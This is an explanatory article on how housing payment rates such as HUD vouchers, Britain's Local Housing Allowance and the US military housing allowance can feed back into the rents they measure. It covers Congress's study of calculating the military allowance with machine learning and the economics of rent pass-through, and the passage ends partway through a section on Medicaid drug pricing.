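# When an AI-set payment rate shifts the market prices it is supposed to measure

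## Payments that are meant to follow market rents

Many governments help people on low incomes, and some of their own employees, to rent homes on the private market. Rents vary by area and size of home, so housing programmes usually set a separate payment rate for each combination. The payment rate is the amount, or the maximum, that the programme pays towards the rent. Officials estimate local rents from surveys, leases or listings, and use this estimate, called the measured rent, to set the next payment rate.

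This arrangement assumes that market rents do not depend on what the programme pays. The assumption is fairly safe where recipients, the tenants whose rent the programme supports, are few and landlords ignore the rate. It is less safe where recipients rent a large share of the homes and their landlords know exactly what the programme will pay. A higher rate may then push up some rents, and if those rents enter the data, officials may set a higher rate than they otherwise would have.

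### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical town, two-bedroom homes have rented for $1,000 a month for some time. A housing agency pays recipients, who live in two of every five of these homes, up to the average rent. The payment rate and the measured rent are therefore both $1,000. This is also the base rent, which represents what the homes would rent for if the payment rate had not changed.

1. The agency collects data on rents. This year its sample happens to include too many expensive, newly renovated homes.
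2. From the sample it estimates an average rent of $1,100, which is $100 too high.
3. It raises the payment rate to $1,100.
4. Landlords respond. Those who let to recipients put up the rent on the same, unchanged homes by $50, to $1,050. The others go on charging $1,000.
5. The agency collects new data, this time from a sound sample, and finds an average rent of $1,020. The next rate will start from there.

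The second year's data no longer contain the sampling mistake, but $20 of its effect remains. Anyone who read the town's leases would also arrive at $1,020, so the $20 is not an error in the ordinary sense. Rents are higher because the payment was higher, while the homes, local wages and the number of people looking for somewhere to live are the same.

A rent increase of $50 for every $100 increase in the payment is on the high side. It is close to Collinson and Ganong's estimate for American housing vouchers, which was 46 cents per dollar over six years (*How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, 2018). The central estimate in *Saving private renters*, a September 2026 report by the British think tank the Resolution Foundation, is much lower, at about 10p in the pound.

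A 10 per cent mistake in step 2, however, is realistic. For years the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) got detailed local rent figures only once a decade, from the census. When HUD added the 2000 census results to its calculations in 2005, the rate for a two-bedroom home rose by 22 per cent in Rhode Island and fell by 11 per cent in Greater Boston. According to Collinson and Ganong, in the years before that correction HUD's local adjustments predicted rent changes slightly less well than a single national trend would have.

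### Three programmes

Most real programmes base the rate on a percentile of the rents in an area rather than the average. The 30th percentile, for example, is the rent that 30 homes in every 100 do not exceed, and the median is the 50th percentile. Programmes also differ in who receives the money and in what happens when a tenant finds a home that rents for less than the rate.

The Housing Choice Voucher is HUD's largest rental assistance programme. A family with a voucher rents a home on the private market and typically pays 30 per cent of its income, while a local housing agency pays the landlord the rest, up to a ceiling. The agency may set that ceiling anywhere from 90 to 110 per cent of the area's Fair Market Rent (HUD, 2025). HUD's *Fair Market Rents for the Housing Choice Voucher Program* (2026) defines this figure as HUD's best effort to estimate the 40th percentile of what recent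 movers pay, including utilities, for homes of standard quality. In some metropolitan areas, HUD requires agencies to use separate figures for each ZIP code. If a family rents below the ceiling, the agency keeps the saving, because the family's share depends on its income. For the same reason, the agency generally pays each extra dollar if the rent then rises towards the ceiling.

Vouchers help more than 5 million people in 2.3 million families, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), although the number of households fell by about 10,000 between December 2024 and December 2025. Congress provided $31.9 billion to renew vouchers in fiscal 2025, according to *Housing Choice Vouchers*, a guide by the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC). The Fair Market Rents for fiscal 2027 took effect on 1 October 2026, except where local agencies asked HUD to reconsider them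 and kept the old figures in the meantime. HUD's budget for that year was still unsettled in late November, when Johnson (2026) reported in *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess* that lawmakers had until 11 December to extend federal funding or face a government shutdown.

Britain's Local Housing Allowance is the most that a low-income private renter can receive towards rent through Universal Credit or Housing Benefit. Each of 192 areas has five rates, ranging from a room in a shared home to four bedrooms, and the Resolution Foundation counts 1.9 million households that rely on the allowance. *Section 2* of the official guidance for rent officers puts each rate at the 30th percentile of a list of rents payable in the year to 30 September, subject to a national cap. Until March 2011 the rate was the median. Rent officers build the list from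 the rents of tenants who do not receive housing benefit, according to *How Local Housing Allowance is calculated*, a guide by the housing charity Shelter. A claimant cannot receive more than the actual rent, and one whose rent is above the rate has to pay the difference. The Chartered Institute of Housing's *Affordability in the private rented sector* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of claimants had rents above the rate by early 2026.

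Although the British rate is meant to follow market rents, ministers ended the automatic link in 2012 and have frozen the rates in nine of the past 14 years. They last reset them in April 2024, using rents from the year to September 2023 (IFS, *Freezes in housing support once again widen geographic disparities for low-income renters*, 2025). On 28 October 2026 the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions confirmed that the rates would stay unchanged for 2027–28 (McFadden, *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*, 2026). By the end of that financial year, the most recent rents used to set them will be about four and a half years old.

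Cost strongly influences these decisions. *Housing Benefit* (Bird and Timms, 2026), a parliamentary exchange, puts the department's annual spending on all housing support for people on low incomes at around £38 billion. Another exchange, *Local Housing Allowance* (Franklin and Timms, 2026), puts the cost of the 2024 increase at £7 billion over five years. The Resolution Foundation also describes successive governments as reluctant to raise the rates in case landlords absorbed the increase, which is the fourth step of the loop.

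A freeze stops rents from feeding back into the payment rate, so rents charged since April 2024 have not affected it. The Resolution Foundation wants the government to reset the rate to the 30th percentile of local rents every year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) wants regular updates based on current local rents, at whatever level of generosity ministers choose. Either reform would restore the feedback, but that does not justify the freeze, which has its own distortions. IFS compares two otherwise identical families whose two-bedroom homes were both at the 30th percentile in the year to September 2023. By November 2025, the family in Colchester had an estimated shortfall of £227 a month and the family in Canterbury had one of £82. The shortfalls differed only because rents had grown faster in Colchester.

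The US military's Basic Allowance for Housing works differently because the money belongs to the tenant. It goes to service members in the 50 states who do not have government quarters, at rates based on median local rents plus utilities. A member who rents for less than the allowance keeps the difference, and one who rents for more pays it. *Basic Allowance for Housing*, published by the Department of War (as the Defense Department now calls itself), presents this as a freedom to save on rent "without a penalty". When it announced the 2026 rates, the Department of War (2025) expected to pay $29.9 billion to about one million members, or roughly $2,500 a month each. The rates rose by an average of 4.2 per cent on 1 January. Congress has ordered a study of calculating the allowance with machine learning, but ordering a study does not put such rates into use.

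### What a model is asked to match

A predictive model is a rule that uses known information to estimate something not yet known. It may be a short formula or a machine-learning system with millions of adjustable numbers. Either way, someone has to choose a training target, which is the quantity in past data that the model's estimates should match, and an objective, which is the score that measures how well they match. Fitting the model means adjusting its numbers to get the best possible score.

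HUD uses a small model of this kind. HUD's main source of rent data, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, arrives late, so the rates for October 2026 rest largely on rents from 2024 or earlier. To bring those rents forward by a year, the model takes a weighted average of two measures of rent growth, one from private companies such as Zillow and CoStar and the other from the government's consumer price index. Its training target is the yearly change in the rents that recent movers reported to the census survey between 2018 and 2024. Its objective is to minimise the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss), so one miss of four points counts for more than two misses of two points. The error was lowest with a weight of about 55 per cent on the private data and about 45 per cent on the price index. HUD intends to retrain the model by refitting these weights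 as new survey years come in.

British estimates of the share of homes that the frozen rates still cover show how much the choice of target matters. IFS put the share at around 10 per cent of homes not occupied by housing benefit recipients, while CIH gives around 20 per cent of the market in England. Crisis' *No home to go to*, a 2026 report by a coalition of charities and landlords that is campaigning against the freeze, found that the rates covered fewer than 2 per cent of homes advertised across Great Britain. The dates and methods differ, but part of the gap probably reflects the difference between the rents that sitting tenants pay and those that landlords ask of new tenants. A model trained on listings and a model trained on existing leases could both be accurate yet produce very different payment rates.

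Neither target would distinguish a rent increase caused by new workers moving to town from one caused by a higher payment. In the invented town, a model that forecast an average of $1,020 for the second year would have zero error.

A payment rate that forecasts market rents can also change them, because the agency publishes it, landlords can look it up, and recipients can pay more rent than they could before. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, where publishing a prediction, or acting on it, changes the outcome being predicted. A rain forecast may change what people do, but it doesn't change the weather, so a long run of small errors is good evidence that the forecaster's model has captured something about the weather. In a town with few recipients and plenty of empty homes, a payment rate might also have almost no effect on what it predicts.

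HUD projects rents from 2025 into fiscal 2027 using a forecasting model for each area. It chose the models from three types when it prepared the fiscal 2020 rates, picking the type with the lowest error. HUD had planned to repeat the selection for fiscal 2025 but still has not done so, because rents swung so sharply between 2020 and 2024 that it does not trust those years to show which model is best for the long term. Swings of that size are easy to notice, but if the programme itself had added a few dollars a month to rents, the increase would look like ordinary growth.

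An agency that wants a model to set its payment rate therefore has to choose what the model should predict. It can choose the rent that landlords will charge, including anything the payment adds, or the base rent, which they would have charged had the rate not moved. Leases record only the first, so someone has to infer the second. If each year's data kept agreeing with the model, how would anyone know that the model had begun to measure its own effect on rents?

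## The plan to calculate US military housing allowances with AI

Each year the Department of War calculates the Basic Allowance for Housing from a survey of rental homes. In the defence act for fiscal 2023, Congress asked whether an algorithm should calculate it instead. CNA, a federally funded research centre, studied the question for *The Fourteenth Quadrennial Review of Military Compensation* (Department of Defense, 2025), a review of military pay that the president must order every four years. The study also describes the existing method, which involves much more human judgement than one would guess from the published rates.

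### From vacant homes to a monthly payment

The department divides the country into about 300 military housing areas, each a group of ZIP codes around one or more bases. It prices six types of home in each area and matches each type to one or two pay grades. Grades beginning with E are for enlisted members, W for warrant officers and O for commissioned officers. A final E, as in O1E, marks an officer with prior enlisted service.

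| Type of home | Grade with dependents | Grade without dependents |
|---|---|---|
| One-bedroom apartment | – | E4 |
| Two-bedroom apartment | – | O1 |
| Two-bedroom townhouse or duplex | E5 | O1E |
| Three-bedroom townhouse or duplex | E6 | O3E |
| Three-bedroom detached house | W3 | O6 |
| Four-bedroom detached house | O5 | – |

The other grades get rates derived from these. Grades E1 to E3 share the E4 rate. For members with dependents, that rate is by law halfway between the cost of a two-bedroom apartment and the cost of a two-bedroom townhouse.

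Data collection runs from March to July, the busiest season for military moves. The survey covers vacant homes, so it mostly records the rents landlords ask of new tenants. A commercial database supplies prices, updated monthly, for more than 100,000 apartments. A contractor adds listings from sources such as Zillow and verifies the rents. The housing offices on military bases contribute local knowledge and check that the homes are suitable.

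Staff leave out mobile homes, studio apartments, furnished and seasonal lets, subsidised housing and homes with age restrictions. Each remaining home must be in good repair, in an area where civilians earn about as much as service members, and outside any neighbourhood with more than twice the national crime rate. It must also be in one of the ZIP codes where 90 per cent of the area's service members live. This keeps the survey close to the market that members use, but makes it more likely to include any rents that the allowance has raised.

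The department aims to sample 30 to 75 homes of each type in each area. CNA says this is enough to estimate the median rent to within 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The $100 sampling error in the hypothetical town would be just inside that margin. With six types of home in 300 areas, the survey produces about 1,800 medians a year. If every sample only just met the target, roughly 90 medians would be off by more than 10 per cent before any correction. Where there are too few homes to sample, staff may rely on general trends in housing costs or ask the owners of seasonal lets what they would charge for a full year.

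The department adds the average cost of electricity, heating fuel, water and sewerage for each type of home to its median rent. The utility figures come from five years of census survey data that are two to seven years old, so staff scale them up with the consumer price index.

The department then smooths the rates to compensate for small samples, limit jumps from one year to the next and ensure that a higher grade gets more than a lower one. Market rents often don't follow the ranking of grades. The pay scale is based on detached houses costing more than townhouses with the same number of bedrooms. But in 2021 the average three-bedroom townhouse or duplex rented for $1,456 a month and the average three-bedroom detached house for $1,183, because townhouses tend to be in more expensive places. When a local survey shows the same pattern, the department has to override it. The department publishes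 a guide to its method, but an outsider could not reproduce the rates from it.

For most grades the department then interpolates, which means adding a fixed share of the difference in cost between two types of home to the lower cost. In the department's example, a three-bedroom townhouse, the standard for an E6 with dependents, costs $1,000 a month, and a three-bedroom detached house, the standard for a W3, costs $1,200. An E7 gets $1,000 plus 36 per cent of the $200 difference, or $1,072. Interpolation means the department doesn't have to survey a separate type of home for every grade, but an error in the cost of one type affects the rates for several grades. If the survey had mistakenly put the detached house at $1,300, the E7 would have got $1,108, and the rates for the six other grades between E6 and W3 would also have gone up.

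The amount paid is slightly less than the estimated cost, because the department expects members to cover some of it themselves. Their share is 5 per cent of the national average rate for their grade, so it is the same dollar amount everywhere. If the national average for a grade were $2,000, the share would be $100, which is 10 per cent of the cost of a $1,000 home but about 3 per cent for a $3,000 one. In the past the target share has ranged from zero to 15 per cent.

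New rates take effect on 1 January. If the rate for an area falls, members already there keep the old one until they move to a new posting, drop in rank or have a change in dependents. Newcomers get the lower rate, so two people of the same rank in the same town can receive different amounts.

CNA compared the 2023 rates with the rent and utility bills of civilians who had similar incomes after paying for housing. The average allowance was higher than civilian spending for every group except W1s without dependents, and for E2s with dependents it was 60 per cent higher. But in more than half of the housing areas, the yearly changes for different grades differ by more than 10 percentage points, so one grade's rate may rise by 8 per cent while another's falls by 3 per cent in the same town.

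### Rates that trail the market

The department surveys rents from March to July and pays the resulting rates throughout the following calendar year, so the data are about six months old when a rate takes effect and about 18 months old when it expires. This lag matters little when rents are stable. If rents rose steadily by 2 per cent a year, someone moving in the summer would get an allowance about 2 per cent too low. CNA considers that gap minor compared with everything else that affects what a member pays.

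San Diego was different in 2022. The table shows how much Zillow's index of rents in the metropolitan area and the allowance for an E5 with dependents have each changed since January 2020. That allowance is meant to cover a two-bedroom townhouse.

| | Jan 2021 | Jul 2021 | Jan 2022 | Jul 2022 | Jan 2023 | Jul 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow rent index | +3.5% | +12.6% | +22.0% | +33.0% | +32.5% | +39.2% |
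| Allowance | +3.5% | +3.5% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +33.1% | +33.1% |

An E5 who arrived in July 2022 received almost the same allowance as one who had arrived in 2020, although the index had risen by a third. In January 2023 the allowance rose by 32 per cent.

The lag can't explain all of this. The survey for the 2022 rate took place between March and July 2021, and by July the index was 12.5 per cent higher than a year earlier. If lag were the only problem, the rate should have risen in January 2022, but it fell by 2.6 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from the sample, the smoothing, or a real difference between two-bedroom townhouses and the wider market. In Honolulu, too, the average allowance fell in 2022 while commercial indices were rising steeply. Faster data alone might not have prevented either fall.

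CNA considered several ways to shorten the lag, most of which don't require AI. The department could set rates twice a year, raise them in particular areas when rents jump, add expected rent growth to each January's rate, or use commercial indices to adjust rates between surveys. By law, the allowance can normally change only when basic pay does, so more frequent updates would need legislation. They would also be expensive, because the department would start paying higher rates sooner. The survey contract costs only about $1.7 million a year, compared with allowances of $26.8 billion at the time of the study, but CNA estimated that an extra 5 per cent across the board would cost nearly $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024. Raising the members' own share from 5 to 8 per cent would recover a little over 3 per cent of the total.

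### How AI entered the discussion

In late September 2022, after rents had surged, the department announced temporary allowance increases in 28 housing areas. At the time, a group of service members and civilians was looking for a final project for a fellowship at the AI Accelerator, a research programme that the Department of the Air Force runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They chose the housing allowance, according to the DAF AI Accelerator's *Phantom Fellowship Program Culminates in BAH Optimization Project* (2023).

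The fellows split into three teams. One built a prototype tool for monitoring supply and demand in local rental markets, which the existing method does not take into account. Another tried to reproduce the allowance from public census and price data alone, hoping to replace or supplement a data-gathering process that the fellows said took seven months. The third collected listings from the web so that officials could check the rates whenever a market spiked. On 8 December the fellows presented their work to the Pentagon office that sets military pay policy. An economist there said that the department could build on the ideas. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for any of the prototypes.

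In section 662 of the fiscal 2023 defence act, Congress asked the department to recommend whether it should have an outside organisation develop an "objective, data-driven algorithm" for the allowance. Before CNA's answer came out, Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, proposed going straight to a trial. His bill of August 2023 would have required the department to seek an agreement under which an outside organisation would use machine learning and AI to calculate monthly rates for at least 15 housing areas. According to DefenseScoop's *House bill would require Pentagon to try commercial algorithms to calculate BAH* (2023), the organisation had to be nationally recognised in single-family housing and hold data on local rents nationwide. The three-page bill gave few other directions for the trial. An unsigned version of the fiscal 2024 defence act contained much the same instruction.

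### CNA's case for and against an algorithm

By January 2025, when the department published the pay review, CNA had concluded that a commercial algorithm might be useful, but it admitted it did not know how well such models predict rents.

The plan is attractive partly because property companies gather rent data more efficiently than the department's survey does. HUD already uses indices from six commercial sources for its Fair Market Rents. These indices cannot replace the survey as they are, because they do not match the boundaries of military housing areas or exclude neighbourhoods that the department considers unsuitable. But they could help update the cost of a home that the department has already defined.

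Machine learning might go further by estimating the price of that home directly, using what economists call a hedonic pricing model. Such a model predicts the price of something from its characteristics. Suppose a model estimated from a town's listings that an extra bedroom adds $300 a month to the rent and a seafront location adds $500. It could then predict the rent of a two-bedroom home inland, even in a year when most of the vacant homes were by the sea. CNA gives a similar example, in which demand for holiday and retirement homes near water distorts a general rent index. A hedonic model could also make better use of small samples, since listings for every type of home would help it estimate what a bedroom or a location is worth.

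CNA thought that the main benefit of an experiment might be to find out whether AI can forecast rents, because a good forecast would remove the lag. It was cautious because the median error of about 2 per cent that Zillow and Redfin advertise is for the value of homes already on the market, whose asking prices are public. The department would need to know how average rents in an area will change over a year or more. HUD had begun to forecast rents by then but was not yet confident in its ability to do so.

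CNA objects most firmly to using AI to decide which homes are "adequate". The law requires the allowance to reflect the cost of adequate housing for civilians with comparable incomes. The department could simply pay what such civilians spend, but it currently decides which homes are adequate and then estimates what they cost. CNA argues that deciding what is adequate is "not an appropriate responsibility" for machine learning, because designers or trainers may steer an AI system towards aims that nobody else can see, and because a system trained on the internet may represent reality poorly. The second reason applies better to a chatbot than to a model trained on rents.

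A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. Rental data show what homes cost and sometimes who lives in them, but not which homes are good enough. A model can learn that only if someone writes down a standard or labels examples. Even so, setting the standard is hard to separate from estimating the price. The crime limit and the list of eligible ZIP codes are judgements about adequacy, and they determine which rents enter the data. A company that trained its model on every available listing would change the standard without anyone deciding to.

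Matching civilian spending would avoid most of these judgements, but on CNA's figures it would mean cutting the average allowance for almost every grade. Service members' own choices are not an obvious standard either. *An Evaluation of Basic Allowance for Housing (BAH) Adequacy Standards* (Pikulin, Cheng and Rosenquist, 2026) analysed 50,255 responses to a CNA survey of recipients and found that 84 per cent of those living off base were not in the type of home their rate assumes. They tended to choose more bedrooms than comparable civilians and were more likely to live in detached houses. Nearly half spent at least 5 per cent more than their allowance, even after accounting for the share they are supposed to pay themselves.

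That does not prove that the rates are too low. Many of those members had bought homes or chosen larger ones, and among renters who stayed within their standard, 24 per cent overspent by that much. Because the department uses a median, some homes of the right type will always cost more than the rate. Members' perceptions are also an unreliable guide, since 46 per cent of those who said the allowance did not cover their expenses reported costs no higher than the allowance.

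Pikulin and colleagues recommend investigating a "dynamic model" that would bring rates closer to the costs members face in each local market, but they don't specify what kind of model it should be. The results would depend heavily on how the model measured those costs. If it used members' own spending, as the military did before 1998, new rates would partly reflect earlier ones, because the allowance influences how much members spend.

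If the department adopted an algorithm, CNA would want officials to test how it handles missing information before using it, then keep checking that it performed well on new data and was not "trending in an unexplained direction". These checks are sensible for ordinary faults, but they might miss a feedback loop, which CNA does not list among the risks of an algorithm. In another chapter, CNA judges that landlords probably lack the power to set rents in response to the allowance.

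### Section 624

Congress ordered a study in section 624 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). The provision had appeared earlier that year in the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the act. *Improving Servicemember Quality of Life*, the committee's summary of the act, gives the aim as making sure the allowance keeps up with rising rents. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text under the title *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 624*.

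Section 624 leaves open whether AI should calculate the rates, whereas Bacon's bill assumes it should. One or more outside organisations must first assess whether the current allowance is adequate, including how far members have to commute and whether they can afford local housing. They must then review the existing method and, where appropriate, propose more accurate and efficient ones. They must also judge whether using machine learning and AI is feasible and advisable, and include them in the proposals only if so.

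The Secretary must choose at least 15 housing areas for the study, taking account of geography, the ranks of the members living there, whether they have dependents, and local economic conditions. One of the economic factors is the cost of private mortgage insurance, which is odd because the department bases the allowance on rents. Fifteen areas would be about 5 per cent of the total, and a model that worked in 15 large cities could still fail in a small town with few vacant homes, where the present survey also works poorly.

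Each proposed rate must accurately reflect local housing prices and be high enough for military families to obtain adequate and affordable housing in the area. A rate could be accurate but insufficient where most homes are too expensive or too small, which leaves open what a model should aim for. Neither requirement covers the possibility that the rate itself would change local prices.

Whoever carries out the study needs access to local rent data and expertise in data analysis and machine learning. Congress also excluded any organisation that has taken part in "anticompetitive price-fixing in a real estate market". Bacon's bill, as DefenseScoop described it, had no such condition. The section does not define price-fixing or specify whether a company that settled a lawsuit without admitting fault would be eligible. This could be important because a few firms hold much of the industry's data.

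The department must keep paying the existing rates in the chosen areas throughout the study. The study is therefore a shadow test, in which researchers compare a model's rates with the market but no one is paid according to them. A faulty model won't affect members' allowances during the study, but landlords will have no new rates to respond to.

Congress gave the Secretary until 30 September 2026 to "seek to enter into" an agreement for the study, which is a weaker duty than having to sign one. The organisation would then have up to three years to finish, and the Secretary another 120 days to send Congress a report evaluating the proposed methods and recommending any new laws. If the two sides signed on that date, the report would be due by late January 2030. In the meantime, the department must brief the armed services committees on progress every year, starting by mid-June 2026.

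Whatever happens to the study, a separate part of section 624 requires the department to publish a clear explanation of how it sets the allowance, update that explanation at least once a year, and tell members who move or change rank what type of rental home their rate is meant to support. CNA had warned that publishing the complete method would be difficult because it uses proprietary data and officials need room to correct odd results. A commercial algorithm could make disclosure even harder if its owner wanted to keep its workings secret.

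### Progress by December 2026

No agreement for the study was publicly known by early December 2026, two months after the deadline. The department may have signed a contract without announcing it, or it may have sought a partner and not found one. Either would fit the wording of the law.

The fiscal 2027 defence act was also unfinished. The House passed its version in July while the bill was stalled in the Senate, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In mid-November, *Defense, 2027*, a summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784.

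The House proposals that have attracted attention would not change how the housing allowance is calculated. Army Times' *Military pay raises, changes to housing allowance* (2026) describes a proposal to stop counting the housing allowance as income when officials decide who qualifies for the Basic Needs Allowance, a payment for low-income military families. The House Armed Services Committee's draft lists this change among its provisions on allowances.

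The department can raise the allowance temporarily after a disaster, during an influx of military personnel, or where housing costs differ from the current rates by more than 20 per cent, but this power expires on 31 December 2026. *Subcommittee on Military Personnel En Bloc #3* (2026), a package prepared for the House Armed Services Committee's June meeting, includes an amendment by Representative Marilyn Strickland, a Washington Democrat, that would make the power permanent. If Congress lets it lapse, the department will lose one of its few ways to respond to a sudden jump in rents between January updates.

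The 2027 rates were not yet out in early December, which was not unusual, since the Department of War had released the 2026 rates on 11 December 2025. On its normal timetable, the department would have finished collecting rents for the 2027 rates in July, two months before the deadline for seeking a partner to study a new method.

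## Why a higher payment can raise rents

In the hypothetical town, landlords who rented to recipients raised their rents by $50 when the payment rate rose by $100. The pass-through, which is the amount a one-dollar rise in the payment rate adds to the rent of an unchanged home, was therefore 50 cents. Landlords might raise rents this way for several reasons, and each should produce a different pattern in the rents.

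| Why rents rise | Which rents rise | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients can afford more and homes are scarce | All rents in that part of the market | Fades as developers add homes |
| Recipients pay nothing extra below a ceiling | Recipients' rents only | Stops at the ceiling |
| Landlords use the published rate as a guide | Homes aimed at recipients | Asking rents cluster at the rate soon after an announcement |
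| Landlords want to raise the next rate | Homes that officials survey | Strongest where one owner has many of the homes |

### More money for the same homes

A higher payment lets recipients look for bigger or better homes and lets some people who were living with relatives rent their own. If the supply of homes can't keep up with the added demand, tenants outbid one another and rents rise, even for tenants who get no help.

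The size of the increase depends on the elasticities of demand, D, and supply, S. When the price of rental housing rises by 1 per cent, tenants rent D per cent less of it, and landlords and builders offer S per cent more. Both D and S are positive.

Suppose the government pays a small part of every tenant's rent, worth $1 a month on a typical home, and landlords raise the rent by a share f of that dollar. Tenants still pay 1 − f less than before, so the amount of housing they want grows in proportion to D × (1 − f). The higher rent brings in extra housing in proportion to S × f. The market settles where the two are equal, which gives:

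landlords' share = D / (D + S)

If the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the town has plenty of land to build on, with a supply elasticity of 2, landlords get 0.5 / 2.5, or 20 cents of each dollar. On a crowded island with a supply elasticity of 0.1, they get 0.5 / 0.6, or 83 cents. Building takes time, so a single town can have a low supply elasticity in the first year, like the island, and a high one ten years later.

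The formula assumes that landlords compete and that every tenant gets the subsidy. If only two tenants in five got it, and they were otherwise like their neighbours, rents on the island would rise by about 33 cents rather than 83. But the other three would pay the increase too, without a subsidy to cover it.

### Increases that the tenant does not pay for

A family with a housing voucher might pay $450 a month towards a home renting for $900, under a ceiling of $1,000. If the landlord raises the rent to $1,000, the housing agency's payment rises from $450 to $550, while the family's share, which depends on its income, stays the same. The family has no financial reason to object or move. Collinson and Ganong therefore argue that when a ceiling rises, landlords can raise rents without worrying that voucher holders will leave. Economists call this price discrimination, which means charging one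 group of customers more for the same thing.

Recipients' rents could also rise without any landlord planning it. *Incidence and Price Discrimination* (2013), an early version of Collinson and Ganong's study, models a market where some landlords ask more than others for homes in equally good neighbourhoods. Voucher holders have little reason to avoid the expensive ones. They are also in a hurry, because a family typically has three months to use a new voucher before losing it, and roughly one in three fails to find a home in time. A higher ceiling lets them rent more of the overpriced homes. Recipients' average rent then goes up even if the rent on each home stays the same, so a study would have to follow individual homes to distinguish this from pass-through.

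Neither explanation works well for tenants who rent above the ceiling, because they pay every extra dollar themselves. In the early version's data, 40 per cent of voucher holders were in this position, although Collinson and Ganong suspected that errors in the records had inflated the figure. In Britain, more than half of claimants rent above the Local Housing Allowance. If the rate rises but stays below their rent, they have more money left each month and still have as much reason to resist a rent increase.

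### Money the tenant can keep

A cash allowance gives every tenant a reason to resist a higher rent. Consider two service members who are each entitled to as much as $1,500 a month for housing and each rent a home for $1,300. The member in the United States receives the full $1,500 and keeps the remaining $200, while the military pays the member abroad only the actual rent, up to the maximum. If both landlords raise the rent by $100, the member in the United States loses $100 a month and the member abroad loses nothing.

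Under the overseas rules, described in the Defense Travel Management Office's *Overseas Housing Allowance*, officials calculate the maximum from the rents that members actually pay and set it high enough to cover the full rent of 80 per cent of members with dependents. Most members therefore have little to gain from finding a cheaper home. In its housing advice, the U.S. Army tells members in Italy whose rent is below the maximum that it is "in your best interest to negotiate upgrades" and pay more. The upgrades may be real improvements, so the extra rent is not all pass-through, but officials still count it when they set the next maximum.

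Cash also adds less to demand. Suppose tenants want to spend 20 cents of each extra dollar of income on housing. If every tenant receives an extra dollar in cash, the rent rises by 0.2 / (D + S), whereas a dollar of subsidy tied to the rent raises it by D / (D + S). In the two examples above, the results are:

| | Supply elasticity of 2 | Supply elasticity of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy tied to the rent | 20 cents | 83 cents |
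| Cash the tenant may keep | 8 cents | 33 cents |

The exact figures depend on the assumed elasticities, but cash should never raise rents more than the subsidy does, because both payments leave tenants better off and the subsidy also makes housing cheaper relative to other goods.

In the Department of Defense's pay review, CNA argues that members gain by bargaining with landlords because the domestic allowance doesn't depend on what they spend. It considers the overseas allowance "much more likely to affect rents". The comparison is convincing, but it doesn't show that the domestic allowance has no effect on rents. To bargain, a member needs another home to choose from, and there may not be one near a busy base in a tight market.

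HUD once ran a similar type of voucher. From 1983 until the early 2000s, according to Collinson and Ganong, it paid a fixed subsidy equal to the payment standard minus a set percentage of the tenant's income. A tenant who found a home for $50 less therefore paid $50 less, whereas under the present rules the agency saves the $50.

### Rents that gather at a published rate

A landlord setting a rent has to guess what tenants will pay. This is easier near a military base because the department publishes the allowance for every pay grade and area. A landlord with a two-bedroom townhouse can look up the rate for an E5 with dependents and ask for that amount. This could happen even when tenants keep any allowance they don't spend on rent, as long as enough of them accept the price.

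The payment rate could raise or lower average rents. If the rate is $1,500, a landlord who would have asked for $1,300 may ask for $1,500, while another who would have asked for $1,600 may drop to $1,500 to attract service members. A cluster of rents at the rate would show that landlords respond to it, but not that it had raised average rents.

In one part of the market, rents cluster at the allowance because of contracts. Private companies run most military family housing in the United States, and their agreements forbid them to charge more than the allowance. In January 2021, GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the rent in such housing typically equals the allowance. When the rate goes up, these companies can collect the whole increase. Ordinary landlords have no such agreement, and the evidence about them is mostly what people near bases say.

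Brigadier General John Gallemore, who commands the US Air Force's 18th Wing on the Japanese island of Okinawa, said landlords there were "price-matching to the local civilian housing allowance", which was higher than the one for service members (Stars and Stripes, 2026). He said service members were paying about $300 a month out of pocket as a result. From 16 May the military raised their maximum rent by about $400 to $500, depending on rank, which more than covered the gap.

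The rental agencies gave differing accounts of how rents are set. Seaside Housing, which rents to about 650 military families, said that it considers both the market price and what members can afford on their allowance, but that rents depend more on the owner. Joy Housing, with 600 families, mentioned the size of the home and the owner's wishes. Ishiken Housing, with about 150, pointed to rising taxes and maintenance costs. Rents for its two- and three-bedroom homes varied widely, from $1,150 to $1,785 a month, though the homes differ in size. At least one large agency therefore considers the allowance, but these accounts don't show how much lower rents would be if it didn't.

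Complaints from the United States are even harder to interpret. *Leaders face questions over rent increases, spouse employment and more* (Jowers, 2023) reports that a soldier from Fort Carson, Colorado, told Army leaders that the rent on their home had matched every increase in the allowance over the past year. We would expect this if landlords were copying the allowance, but the two would also tend to rise together if landlords ignored it, because the department calculates the allowance from local rents.

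### Prices raised in order to raise the payment

When a government bases its payments on market prices, a seller can also raise a market price to increase the payment. The best evidence comes from Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which pays drug manufacturers a fraction of the average price they charge private buyers.

Suppose a company sells 1,000 prescriptions to private buyers at $100 each. If it raises the price to $110, it loses 200 of those sales and its private revenue falls from $100,000 to $88,000. It also sells 3,000 prescriptions to Medicaid, which pays 85 per cent of the private price. Medicaid patients pay almost nothing themselves, so they keep using the drug, and the company's Medicaid revenue rises from $255,000 to $280,500. The price rise increases the company's total revenue by $13,500, but would have reduced it if the company had sold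 only to private buyers.

Duggan and Scott Morton (2006), in *The Distortionary Effects of Government Procurement*, looked for this behaviour among the 200 best-selling brand-name drugs in 1997 and again in 2002. For each drug they compared the average price with the share of US revenue that came from Medicaid, adjusting for the type of drug, its years on the market and the competition it faced. In 2002 the Medicaid share was under 6 per cent for Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, and nearly 75 per cent for Zyprexa, an antipsychotic.

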